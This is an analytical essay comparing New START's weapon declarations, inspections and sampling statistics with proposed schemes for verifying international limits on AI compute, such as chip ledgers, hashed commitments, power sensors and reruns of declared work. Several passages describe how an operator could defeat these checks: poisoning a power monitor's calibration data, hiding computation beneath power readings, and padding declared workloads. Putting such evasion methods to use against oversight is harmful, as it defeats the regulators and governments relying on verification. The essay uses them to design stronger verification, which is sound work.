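Suppose a country has 300 silos and declares that 280 of them contain missiles, without saying which. An inspector who opens one silo and finds a missile learns almost nothing. To prove the declaration false, inspectors would have to find 281 loaded silos before crews could move missiles between them. If the country has to name its 20 empty silos, a missile in any of them contradicts the list.

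Identifiers make it even easier to show that the list is wrong. If inspectors at a storage site find a missile that the database places at a repair facility 1,000 kilometres away, or one whose identifier is not in the database, then the database is wrong, even though the country's total may be correct.

The entries also have to agree with one another over time:

missiles at the end of the year = missiles at the start + missiles that left the factory − missiles launched − missiles destroyed

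If a country began the year with 500 missiles, received 30, launched 10 and destroyed 15, it should end with 505. The other side can check parts of this sum by watching the factory gate and detecting launches with its own sensors. To keep a missile secret, a country has to falsify the production entry and then keep every later entry consistent with the false one.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause. The crew might have moved the missile three days earlier, within the five-day deadline, or a clerk might have miscopied the identifier. But the owner has to explain one particular missile, which is much easier to check than an explanation of a total. The list helps less with a missile that was never on it, because inspectors can't use it to work out where to look.

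### A ledger for AI chips

Baker adapted this system to computing in 2023. In his hypothetical agreement, each country tells an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and updates the information regularly. It does the same for the machines that make the chips. Chips suitable for data centres are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and places that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time.

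The location rules closely resemble New START's. Baker also suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them. Otherwise, an operator could respond to any request to inspect a particular chip by saying that it had just left. He presents the scheme as a demonstration that methods from nuclear arms control could work, not as a recommendation. It is meant to catch large numbers of hidden or altered chips rather than every missing one.

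A cap on AI compute would cover far more items than the arms treaties did. If a developer with 200,000 chips moved, repaired or replaced one in ten each year, it would have 20,000 changes to report annually, nearly as many as the United States and Russia reported to each other over twelve years. Software would have to produce and compare these records. Storing them would be easy, since a page of text for each of the world's 20 million or so leading AI chips would take only a few dozen gigabytes.

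Baker's scheme records where chips are but not what they do, so a ceiling on computation would also need a record of workloads. An extract from such a ledger might look like this:

| Chip | Dates in March | Site | Status | Declared workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | 1–14 | A | Running | Job 88, training |
| 0417 | 15–17 | Between A and B | In transit | None |
| 0417 | 18–31 | B | Running | Job 91, serving customers |
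| 0902 | 1–31 | A | In storage | None |

An inspector would contradict the ledger by finding chip 0902 running on 10 March, as would an auditor who found from the records of job 88 that it used chip 0417 on 16 March, when the chip was supposedly on a lorry.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that could report their own location. Several servers around the world would each send the chip a message and time the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. If someone extracted the key, however,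 another device could answer from the declared site while the chip worked elsewhere. Until chips are secure enough, inspectors could count them in person and install cameras.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check workloads called "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done. Once a verifier has confirmed enough of the registry, the data centre can show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

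That remainder has to be very small. The developer with 200,000 chips might account for 1.7 billion of its 1.75 billion chip-hours a year, or 97 percent. The other 50 million chip-hours, at 40 percent of rated speed, would still be enough for 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times the EU's threshold for a single model. Under a yearly ceiling, a regulator could count every unexplained hour as if the chip had run at full speed. The missing 3 percent would then use up 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the developer's allowance, which would give it a strong reason to keep good records.

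Workload entries are also harder to test than locations, because the computation is already over. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of a declared workload to see whether it gives the recorded result. This would require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also discuss attaching a secure processor to each chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory, which could be compared with the declared workload. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, although most of the mechanisms they survey would need years of research.

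### What the entries would give away

A complete ledger would contain many secrets, some more damaging than others. Serial numbers reveal little by themselves. The location of a large data centre could help an enemy attack it, but such buildings are hard to hide. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Records of chip transfers would reveal a company's suppliers and its plans to expand.

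Workloads are the most sensitive entries. From them, a competitor could learn when a company started a large training run, how many chips it used and roughly when to expect the new model. The pattern of smaller jobs would show which research the company abandoned and which it expanded. If the ledger included utilisation, it would also show how efficiently the company's software ran. Even the hours at which a military or intelligence agency's chips were busy might reveal sensitive information.

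New START protected its data by restricting who could see it, but the rival government still received the whole list. Giving a rival government a full list of AI workloads is less acceptable, because that government might pass a foreign company's research plans to its own companies.

### Committing to a record before showing it

Cryptography lets a company commit to the contents of a record without revealing them. At the end of each day, the company puts every row of its ledger through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the row produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the row or to find another row with the same string. The company gives the regulator only the strings. If an inspector later asks about chip 0417 on 16 March, the company reveals that row, and the inspector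 recalculates the string and compares it with the one the regulator received.

The company also has to add a long random number to each row before hashing it, and keep that number secret until it reveals the row. Otherwise, an inspector who knew the company's chips, sites and job numbers could hash every plausible row until one produced the right string.

The company can send a single string instead of one for every row. To do this, it combines the strings in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one string remains, which takes 18 rounds for 200,000 rows. The final string commits the company to the whole ledger. To prove that a particular row belongs to the ledger, the company reveals that row and 18 other strings, less than a kilobyte in all.

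The same structure can commit the company to a total. Each row includes the FLOP the chip performed, and each pair includes the sum of the two entries below it, so the final string comes with the ledger's total. When an inspector asks for a row, the company must also show that the sums add up at every step from that row to the top. The inspector sees some subtotals but not the individual jobs behind them. Inspectors would test both the entries and the addition by choosing rows at random.

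Commitment prevents a company from changing its records after it learns which chip an inspector wants to see. It has to happen often, because a company that committed only once a year could invent the whole year's ledger just before committing. Commitment doesn't show that the ledger is accurate or complete. A company could still record a training run as customer service or leave chips out, and the final string would not reveal either.

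If governments hashed everything, they would also lose some of the checks that made New START's list useful. The United States could watch the Votkinsk factory because Russia told it when a missile was about to leave. Analysts can't compare a satellite image of a building with an entry that nobody has revealed. A chip agreement would probably work better if governments disclosed sites, chip numbers and transfers to each other from the start, and used hashed commitments for workloads.

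## Inspecting a sample to test the total

New START's database let each country check the other's arithmetic, but inspectors still had to visit the bases to check the weapons themselves. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. According to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots. Only Type One inspections tested the number of warheads.

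### One missile at one base

The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the procedure. Suppose an American team wants to inspect a Russian silo base. It flies to an agreed airport, and Russia knows that inspectors are coming but not which base they want to inspect. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base.

The base then has one hour to impose a freeze, during which crews may not take missiles off the site, open silo doors, or begin fitting or removing reentry vehicles. At other kinds of base, mobile launchers must stay in their basing areas and submarines in the waters around the port. The freeze is necessary because inspectors may need many hours to arrive. When a team goes straight from one inspection to another, for example, the host has up to 24 hours to take it to the second site.

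When the inspectors arrive, officers tell them how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carries, and the inspectors then choose one missile to check. The order matters because the officers have to commit to a number for every missile before they know which one the inspectors will pick. The freeze has already prevented them from changing the loads.

At the silo, the inspectors use a satellite receiver to confirm that they are in the right place. The receiver belongs to the host, so the inspectors first test it at known reference points and seal it in a case for the journey. If the reading fits the chosen silo, they have to accept it, even if it also fits a neighbouring one.

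The inspectors watch the silo door open, normally from within 50 metres. The crew can then remove the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, and take it to a room or vehicle that the inspectors have already searched. The crew prepares the section out of sight, but the inspectors can watch or seal every exit. Each reentry vehicle has its own cover to hide its exact shape. Inspectors may look at the covers beforehand and measure the rigid ones, which makes it hard to hide two reentry vehicles under one cover.

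Each inspector then gets up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects from no more than five metres away. Afterwards, the team searches the room again for reentry vehicles that the crew might have left out of the count. The inspectors bring tape measures, torches and 100 numbered seals, but no camera. If a question arises about an object, the host photographs it and prints copies for the report.

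Inspectors can also choose a silo that the host has declared empty. If they find a missile inside, they have the right to count its reentry vehicles too.

### Testing an object that should not be nuclear

A missile's front section may carry objects that are not reentry vehicles. The host has to convince the inspectors that these objects are not nuclear, and it may choose to use a neutron detector to do this.

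The escorts first measure the natural background radiation twice, at least 50 metres from the missile, and average the two counts. They use the average to calculate a threshold:

threshold = background + 4 × √background, rounded up

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. The escorts then take two readings close to the object, at a point the inspectors choose. If the average is 140 or less, the object passes.

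Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so the formula leaves a wide margin. An object that emits no neutrons would fail only about three times in 100,000. The test relies on plutonium, which emits neutrons steadily, and would be much less useful for an object containing only highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors use the detector only to check objects that the host says are harmless, not to confirm that a reentry vehicle contains a warhead. Each reentry vehicle counts as a warhead, so a country that fitted empty ones would only use up its own allowance.

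### Why 18 visits replaced 28

START I's quotas allowed 28 inspections a year. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, another official American commentary, divides them into 15 to check declared data or suspect sites, ten to count reentry vehicles, and three at facilities that had closed. Other visits did not count toward the quotas. For example, after a country sent its mobile missiles out on an exercise, the other side could inspect up to 40 percent of the bases involved. Each side could also station permanent monitors at the other's mobile missile factories.

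The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) gives two reasons why fewer visits were enough. A Type One inspection checked both the declared data and the reentry vehicles at a base, which had required two separate inspections under START I. There were also fewer facilities to inspect, with 35 in Russia compared with about 70 across the former Soviet Union under START I. If inspectors never visited the same place twice in a year, the old quota covered 40 percent of the facilities and the new one 51 percent.

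The two governments also wanted to save money. In the text published by NTI, the treaty's preamble calls for verification that is "simplified, and made less costly" compared with START I.

The Union of Concerned Scientists counts each Type One inspection twice, which makes the new quota equal to the old 28. This is a fair measure of the information gathered, but ten combined inspections still cover at most ten bases. The Heritage Foundation's critical assessment, *New START: Potemkin Village Verification*, lists START I's verification measures and concludes that only two survived relatively intact, including the use of national technical means.

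START I and New START both allowed at most ten inspections a year that counted reentry vehicles, but New START's inspections were a stricter test of the warhead total. Under START I, inspectors checked that a missile carried no more than the number of warheads attributed to its type, so a missile that counted as eight warheads passed with eight, five or one. Under New START, the count had to match the number declared for that particular missile.

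Both sides used the inspections heavily. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) counts 328 between February 2011 and the start of the pandemic, which halted them. They never resumed. Each country was allowed 18 inspections a year, which makes 324 for the two over nine years, so they must have used almost their entire quotas.

### What ten inspections can find

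Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has declared the wrong number of warheads for 40 of them, or 10 percent. An inspector who picks one missile at random has a 90 percent chance of choosing a correctly declared one. The chance that ten random picks all miss the false declarations is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

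With 30 inspections, or three years of the full Type One quota, the chance rises to about 96 percent. If only 1 percent of the declarations were false, ten inspections would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one, and even 100 inspections would have only a 63 percent chance.

If 26 percent of the declarations were false, a year's ten random inspections would miss all of the false ones about one time in 20. On statistics alone, a year of clean inspections therefore cannot confidently rule out that a quarter of the missiles carry more warheads than declared.

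These figures assume that every missile is equally likely to be chosen, that the false declarations stay the same, and that inspectors always recognise a wrong number. They also assume that inspectors can pick the same missile twice, but excluding repeats would raise the 65 percent by less than one point. The assumption of equal chances matters more, because inspectors cannot reach a submarine on patrol. A country could put its extra warheads there and correct the load before the submarine returned to port.

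Inspectors also choose a base and then one missile at that base, rather than drawing from the whole force, so the result depends on where the false declarations are. The next table assumes the 400 missiles are divided equally among ten bases.

| Where the 40 misdeclared missiles are | Ten picks from the whole force | One pick at each base | Ten picks at one randomly chosen base |
|---|---|---|---|
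| Four at each base | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Twenty at each of two bases | 65% | 75% | 20% |
| All 40 at one base | 65% | 100% | 10% |

In all three cases, visiting every base once is at least as good as a random draw from the whole force. Using all of a year's inspections at one base leaves the other nine unchecked, so it is a poor strategy unless the cheating is spread evenly. START I allowed at most two reentry-vehicle inspections a year at any one base, which also kept inspectors from repeatedly disrupting the same unit.

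Real inspectors do not have to choose at random. If a satellite has photographed unusual activity at one base, they can go there, and their chance of finding something may be much better than the table shows. Their choices still have to be hard to predict, or the other side will know which bases are safe from inspection.

### Why one extra warhead matters

Suppose inspectors find three reentry vehicles on a missile that should have two. The extra warhead is less than 0.1 percent of the limit of 1,550, and the country's total may still be legal.

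A mismatch is serious because inspectors would be unlikely to find one if the error were isolated. If only one of the 400 missiles had a false declaration, ten random inspections would have a 2.5 percent chance of finding it. If 40 did, the chance of finding at least one would be 65 percent, or 26 times as high. A mismatch therefore gives the other side good reason to inspect more missiles, but it doesn't prove widespread cheating, since honest mistakes may be far more common than cheating.

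Officers also have few excuses for a wrong number, because they stated it that day, after the freeze, for a missile under their own control. If they were wrong about the one missile the inspectors happened to choose, their figures for the others are harder to believe.

Inspecting a small sample can deter cheating. A country that added two warheads to each of 40 missiles would gain 80 warheads, about 5 percent of the treaty limit, but it would face a 65 percent chance of being caught each year.

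### Checking a limit without a list

New START's inspections required each side to tell the other where its missiles were. In the early 1990s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on a device called a buddy tag that would make such disclosure unnecessary.

A country with a limit of 500 missiles receives exactly 500 tags that are very hard to copy. It keeps one near each missile but does not attach it, so no foreign device touches the weapon. When inspectors name a site at short notice, the country has to show one tag for every missile there. A motion sensor in each tag reveals whether someone has moved the tag since the notice, so the country can't bring in spare tags from another site.

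If the country secretly has 550 missiles, 50 of them have no tag. Inspectors who checked ten missiles at random would find at least one untagged missile about 61 percent of the time. They would learn how many missiles were at the sites they visited, but they would not need to know where the rest were or how many the country had in total. The country could still hide the extra missiles at sites inspectors did not know about.

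Inspectors can use tags to count objects, but not to establish what an object is. This is a problem for limits on whole stockpiles, including warheads in storage. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads (2025)* points out that inspections designed for missiles and bombers cannot monitor warheads directly. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography (2026)* describes the underlying conflict between the inspectors' need for enough information to be confident that a warhead is genuine and the owner's need to protect its design.

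A regulator could use similar tags for AI chips. A developer allowed 80,000 chips would get 80,000 tags, and any chip without one would be a violation. The developer would not have to reveal where all its chips were. However, the tags would limit only the number of chips, not how much computation they did.

### Six ways to check AI computing

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to test whether declared work matched the developer's declaration and whether the resulting models met the rules. They would also have to look for undeclared work, both on known chips and in hidden data centres. The paper proposes six "layers" of verification for these tasks.

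| Layer | How it could help | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Governments may not trust the manufacturer, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
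| Analogue sensors and reruns | Power meters help estimate total use, and a trusted cluster repeats some of the declared work | Engineers still have to solve basic technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report false declarations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other's facilities | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

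Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Several together would be more reliable. If six layers each detected a violation half the time, and their failures were independent, at least one would detect it 98 percent of the time.

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but they might well fail for related reasons. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Some security features are already common in AI chips, and engineers could add certain taps and sensors to existing hardware. However, Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

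The scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months and deliberately exempts smaller ones. A limit on total compute could not exempt them, because a thousand H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is more than the EU's threshold for a single model.

### Counting chips at a site

The chip count is the part of a declaration most like a missile count. Inspectors could count the racks in a data centre, open a random selection and compare the serial numbers with the list. As with missiles, if 1 percent of the listed chips were missing or replaced with fakes, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

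Inspectors might not have to repeat the whole count on every visit. Baker describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency puts tamper-evident seals on containers of nuclear material, or monitors the material with cameras. If the seals are intact and the cameras show nobody entering, the agency can rely on its earlier count. This would suit chips in storage. Sealing working racks would be less convenient, because technicians regularly have to replace broken parts.

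A data centre also needs a different kind of freeze. A crew cannot remove a warhead from a missile in a few minutes, but an operator can stop a forbidden training run before the inspectors leave the airport. Inspectors can therefore use a surprise visit to check how many chips are at a site, but they need sensors or records to find out what the chips were used for before the visit.

### What electricity and network traffic reveal

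A November 2026 experiment shows that a simple electrical sensor can reveal a change in what a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded more than 23 hours of its current. A program learned the patterns of current during permitted work, which here meant running a model for users or leaving the chip idle, and raised an alarm when the current looked different.

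The program had been given no examples of training, but it detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson hid by alternating training with permitted work. Detection typically took three seconds. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work alone.

Inspectors could manage one false alarm every 8.8 hours from a single chip, but if a developer had 200,000 chips, each with its own sensor and the same false alarm rate, they would receive more than 500,000 false alarms a day. They would need to combine readings from many chips or ignore brief alarms, which could make short periods of training easier to hide.

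An operator could also sabotage the system during setup. The program uses sample recordings of permitted work to set how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. When Kimpson mixed 18 five-second recordings of training (90 seconds in total) into the 340 used for this purpose, the program completely missed one form of hidden training that it had previously caught. It also raised no extra alarms on permitted work that would have revealed the sabotage. Inspectors would have to make sure that the chip did only permitted work while they recorded it.

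A limit on total compute requires inspectors to know how much computation the chips did, not just that training took place. Power readings are much worse at measuring the amount of computation than at detecting training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute? (2026)* estimates that an operator could hide at least 0.41 of one machine's work without changing the reading. The upper bound is 1.16 machines, which would make the reading almost useless as a limit.

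The bound falls to 0.059 machines under several further restrictions, including rerunning the declared work and assuming that the hidden work is of a known type. The paper calls this a case study rather than a general result. If the same figure held for 200,000 chips, the developer could still hide up to 11,800 chips' worth of work.

Measuring a whole building might be easier in one respect. When thousands of chips train a model together, they pause to exchange results at about the same time, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power (2026)* looks for this rhythm in simulated data. The method has trouble when some training is legal, because it doesn't show which run produced the signal or how large the run was. Under a yearly ceiling, nearly all training would be legal until the developer used up its budget.

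Network traffic could connect the physical activity to the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* proposes recording a hash and timestamp of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If an inspector later asked about a particular day, the developer would have to show that its declared work accounted for that day's traffic. The inspector could keep the hashes without seeing most of the data.

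### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors could check a random sample of declared work using Scher and Thiergart's idea of rerunning it. The developer divides its work into segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each. It commits to these records before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose. For each chosen segment, it supplies the starting state, the code and the data to a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster repeats the work, and inspectors compare the result with the recorded one.

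If 1 percent of equal segments are false, 300 random checks will find at least one with a probability of about 95 percent:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the total number of segments. The developer with 200,000 chips could divide its year's work into 1.75 million segments of 1,000 chip-hours each. Rerunning 300 of them would take 300,000 chip-hours, which is less than 0.02 percent of the original work, or about 34 chips running all year.

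However, 1 percent is a lot of computation for a developer this large. At 40 percent of rated speed, it comes to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To detect with the same confidence false declarations covering 0.1 percent of the segments, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks and ten times as many chips as for 1 percent.

The segments also have to be equal in compute. Suppose the developer declares 1,000 jobs and lies about one that used 10 percent of its compute. If inspectors draw 300 times from the list of jobs, they have only about a 26 percent chance of finding that job. If they instead draw 300 chip-hours and rerun what the chip was doing in each, they are almost certain to find it.

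The calculations so far assume that a rerun always gives a clear answer, but an honest rerun may not reproduce the original exactly. Chips add long lists of numbers in different orders from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding errors. *OVIG (2026)* explains that forcing every digit to match is difficult in systems built for speed. Its method compares the changes that training makes to the model and accepts small differences.

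Inspectors then have to decide how much difference to accept. If 1 percent of honest segments failed, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms, so inspectors should rerun a failed segment again before alleging cheating. A looser tolerance would let some false segments pass. If checks caught only half of the false segments, inspectors would need about 600 checks instead of 300.

Smaller checks could cost less and expose less of the developer's model. *Trusting What You Cannot See (2026)* presents AFTUNE, a system that divides a model into blocks of layers and records what passes between them. A customer can choose which layers and training steps to check, and a protected part of a processor repeats only those. The system is meant for customers who pay another company to adapt or run a model, so a rival government would probably demand stronger protection against tampering.

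A successful rerun shows that the developer could have produced the recorded result in the way it described, but not that the chips did nothing else at the time. A developer might declare that a job took 1,000 chip-hours when efficient software would need only 600, and use the other 400 for secret work. Baker and colleagues therefore want better estimates of how efficiently a given job should run, so that inspectors can recognise inflated declarations. They also say tests are needed to detect code and data designed to make a rerun misleading.

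### Can a rerun show what the work was for?

Inspectors who rerun a sample of the work can usually tell whether it was training or running a finished model, because training changes the model's weights. They can't reliably tell why the developer did the work. Suppose a model writes a million answers to programming questions. The developer might be serving customers or producing training data for its next model. The chips would perform the same operations in both cases, so inspectors couldn't tell which it was even if they reproduced every word.

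This does not matter for a single ceiling on all computation, because both uses count equally, but it matters a great deal if the rules include a sub-limit on training and research or an exemption for safety tests. Inspectors might then trace where the answers went, compare them with customer bills and interview the staff who requested the job. If the developer later declared a training run, inspectors could also check whether the training data included those answers.

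## Dealing with what lies outside the count

New START did not limit every weapon that might matter. Each country had stored warheads that it could put back on its missiles. The United States had converted submarine launch tubes and bombers, and Russia thought the United States could reverse those conversions. Either country could also, in principle, have had undeclared missiles.

### How many warheads each side could add

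New START counted warheads on missiles but not those in storage. According to the Congressional Research Service, Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed to leave out stored warheads in April 2009, when they set the goals for the talks. A country could take a warhead off a missile to meet the limit, store it, and later put it back on, a step arms controllers call uploading.

Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates that the United States could roughly double its deployed warheads with weapons it already has.

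| Part of the American force | Warheads deployed | Possible total | Increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 | 780 | 480 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 970 | 1,920 | 950 | About six months |
| ICBMs | 400 | 800 | 400 | Several years |
| Total | 1,670 | 3,500 | 1,830 | |

Bombers are the quickest to load with more weapons because the Air Force only has to drive the weapons from central storage in New Mexico to the bomber bases. New START would have allowed this, since it counted each bomber as one warhead. A submarine has to return to port before crews can add warheads, so the pace depends on patrol schedules. ICBMs would take years because the Air Force lacks the staff and facilities to work faster.

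These are upper limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* puts the theoretical gain on submarines at 800 to 900 warheads but calls 400 to 500 more realistic. If every missile carried eight warheads, each launch would use all eight, and commanders would lose the option of smaller strikes.

Russia has fewer warheads in reserve. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that in March it had 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and about 810 in storage, so it could increase its deployed force by 45 percent. Their total agrees with the 2,600 that US Strategic Command published the same month, in the first official American estimate of Russia's arsenal for more than thirty years. Knox, using 2025 data, had estimated that Russia could add 1,114 warheads. Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but its submarines would take months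 and its ICBMs several years.

Some analysts whom Knox cites think Russia could add thousands of warheads, because it discloses little and can make new ones. New START never let inspectors count stored warheads, so this is hard to rule out.

### Why empty launchers counted

A country can also expand its force by loading spare missiles from depots into empty launchers. New START did not limit spare missiles, but it limited launchers and bombers to 800, deployed or not, only 100 more than could be deployed. Knox writes that negotiators on both sides feared a "break-out", in which one country would suddenly enlarge its force and leave the other behind.

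Suppose a country has 700 deployed missiles and 300 spares, each able to carry eight warheads. Under a cap of 800 launchers, including empty ones, it can quickly deploy only 100 of the spares, which adds 800 warheads. If empty launchers did not count, it could build 300 extra silos in advance and later deploy all 300 spares, with 2,400 warheads. The launcher cap therefore partly substituted for a cap on spare missiles, and satellites can count silos much more easily than missiles in a depot. But the cap did not stop a country from adding warheads to missiles already in their launchers.

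The margin could be larger than 100 if a country deployed fewer than 700 missiles and bombers. The September 2022 figures imply that the United States had 141 non-deployed launchers and bombers and Russia had 219. Not all of these were available for a break-out, because the category includes test launchers and the tubes of submarines in overhaul.

START I was stricter about mobile missiles. It allowed each side only 250 spare mobile missiles and 110 spare launchers for them, partly because American officials feared that Soviet crews would reload their launchers after firing. By 2010 they were less worried. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia was adding fewer than ten mobile missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and its crews had not practised reloading in the field.

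### Taking a launcher out of the count

A launcher or bomber counted until its owner destroyed or converted it. START I had demanding rules for destruction and conversion, and New START relaxed them to save money.

| Item | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Dig it out to a depth of at least 8 metres, or blow it up to at least 6 | Do either of these, fill it with rubble, earth or gravel, or demonstrate another method |
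| Submarine tubes | Remove the tubes with the surrounding hull, and cut each tube in two | Remove the hatches and any gas generators, which push the missile out |
| Mobile launcher | Cut off the launching mechanism, cut it in two and shorten the vehicle | Cut off the launching mechanism, and repaint the vehicle if it stays in use |
| Bomber | Cut off the tail and wings, and cut the body in two | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the body in two |

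Under START I, a country more or less had to destroy a submarine to stop counting its missile tubes. The United States had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but kept their missile compartments. Each therefore still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, which added 768 non-existent warheads to the American total.

New START let the United States leave these four submarines out of the count once it had shown them to Russian inspectors. The inspectors could check them again during visits to the submarines' bases, up to six times during the treaty and no more than twice per submarine. The United States could also disable four of the 24 tubes on each of its other 14 Trident submarines and keep missiles in the remaining 20.

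A country could remove a bomber from the count by altering it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The altered aircraft had to be distinguishable from nuclear bombers of the same type, and the two kinds could not share a base.

### Russia's objection to 101 missing launchers

When the limits took effect in February 2018, the United States had exactly 800 launchers and bombers by its own count. Russia's Foreign Ministry complained, in a statement carried by TASS, that the Americans had reached this number partly by excluding 56 Trident tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. It said Russia could not confirm that these could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The tubes were the four that the United States had disabled on each of the 14 submarines.

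Russia also objected to the removal of four silos, which the United States used for training. It therefore counted 901 American launchers and bombers, and in May 2021 the ministry was still saying that the United States exceeded the limit by 101 (The New Daily, 2021).

Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the United States could put up to 2,000 warheads on launchers and bombers it had converted, according to Interfax. Eight warheads in each of the 56 tubes and 20 on each of the 41 bombers would make 1,268 warheads. Eight in each of the 96 tubes on the four cruise-missile submarines would bring the total to 2,036, which may explain his figure.

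However, the United States doesn't have enough warheads to fill all this space. By Knox's estimates, the 280 tubes it left working could hold 2,240 warheads, but it has only 1,920 for them. With the extra 56 tubes, the Navy could spread the same warheads over more missiles, but it could not deploy more warheads without making new ones.

The United States replied that it was in full compliance and stood by its conversion procedures. The treaty's wording largely supports the US position. The treaty allowed a country to disable a tube by removing the hatch and gas generator, and an agreed statement allowed disabled and working tubes on the same submarine. If the other side had doubts, the owner had to demonstrate its method, but the doubting side had no right to reject it.

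Russia was still right that the United States could reverse the work. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening the tubes after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire. The Federation of American Scientists expects the job would take several months, if not years, and would meet strong opposition inside the government. A reversible conversion is acceptable as long as inspectors can come back to check it, but Russia lost that assurance when inspections stopped in 2020.

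American officials had to watch for the same problem in Russia. The State Department had to certify every year that conversions had not created ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose, or list any Russian procedures that remained doubtful (State Department, 2025).

### Finding missiles that nobody declared

The two countries relied mainly on national technical means to find undeclared missiles. In the text published by NTI, Article X prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors, and from using "concealment measures that impede verification". A country could not, for example, hide which launcher a missile belonged to during a test. But it could keep its usual methods of cover at ICBM bases and shelter weapons from the weather, so satellites could not always see every mobile launcher at a base.

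These methods can be quite precise. The Federation of American Scientists notes that, because inspections had stopped, the United States relied on them when it assessed that Russia might briefly have exceeded the warhead limit. One of the federation's researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed an agreement that would rely on remote sensing instead of inspectors. It would count launchers and bombers, which are much easier to observe than warheads.

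Mobile missiles were the hardest to find. In the START I talks, the United States first proposed banning them, and some Americans doubted that satellites could count them. The Soviet Union refused the ban, and the two sides agreed instead to let monitors count the missiles at assembly plants.

A fence surrounded each monitored plant, and any vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a mobile ICBM had to use a single gate. Monitors at the gate used scales and other measuring devices to check whether a vehicle held a missile. The Soviet Union might have been able to hide a finished missile in a forest, but it would first have had to get the missile past the gate. One American who worked at Votkinsk found the job very monotonous because months could pass without a missile to inspect.

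Factory monitoring can prevent a hidden stock of missiles from growing, but it cannot reveal missiles that left the plant before the monitors arrived. After 15 years of monitoring, the United States had a good record of the mobile missiles entering and leaving the Russian force. New START then replaced the monitors with a requirement to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory. Critics thought this would make the American count less reliable. Supporters replied that Russia had little reason to hide spares, because it was making so few missiles that it would struggle to fill its 700 permitted places.

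A weapon can also fall outside a treaty because of how the treaty defines its terms, even if no one hides the weapon. New START defined a mobile launcher as a mechanism mounted on a "self-propelled device". Critics pointed out that a railway wagon is not self-propelled, so Russia might claim that missiles on trains did not count. Others argued that the treaty's broader definition of an ICBM launcher covered them. Russia had closed its last base for rail missiles in 2007, so this was not an immediate problem.

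### Idle chips and chips that serve customers

A compute agreement would have to deal with reserves that can be used even faster than stored warheads. Suppose the developer with 200,000 chips uses 60,000 for training and 140,000 to serve customers, all at 40 percent of their rated speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 48 days. If the developer moves every chip to training, and the connections between them are fast enough, the same run takes less than 15 days.

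The switch matters only if the rules contain a sub-limit on training or count customer chips at a discount.

The developer could hardly move all its customer chips to training in secret, since customers would lose their service. But if it moved a fifth of them, or 28,000, customers might notice only slower answers, and its training capacity would rise by 47 percent.

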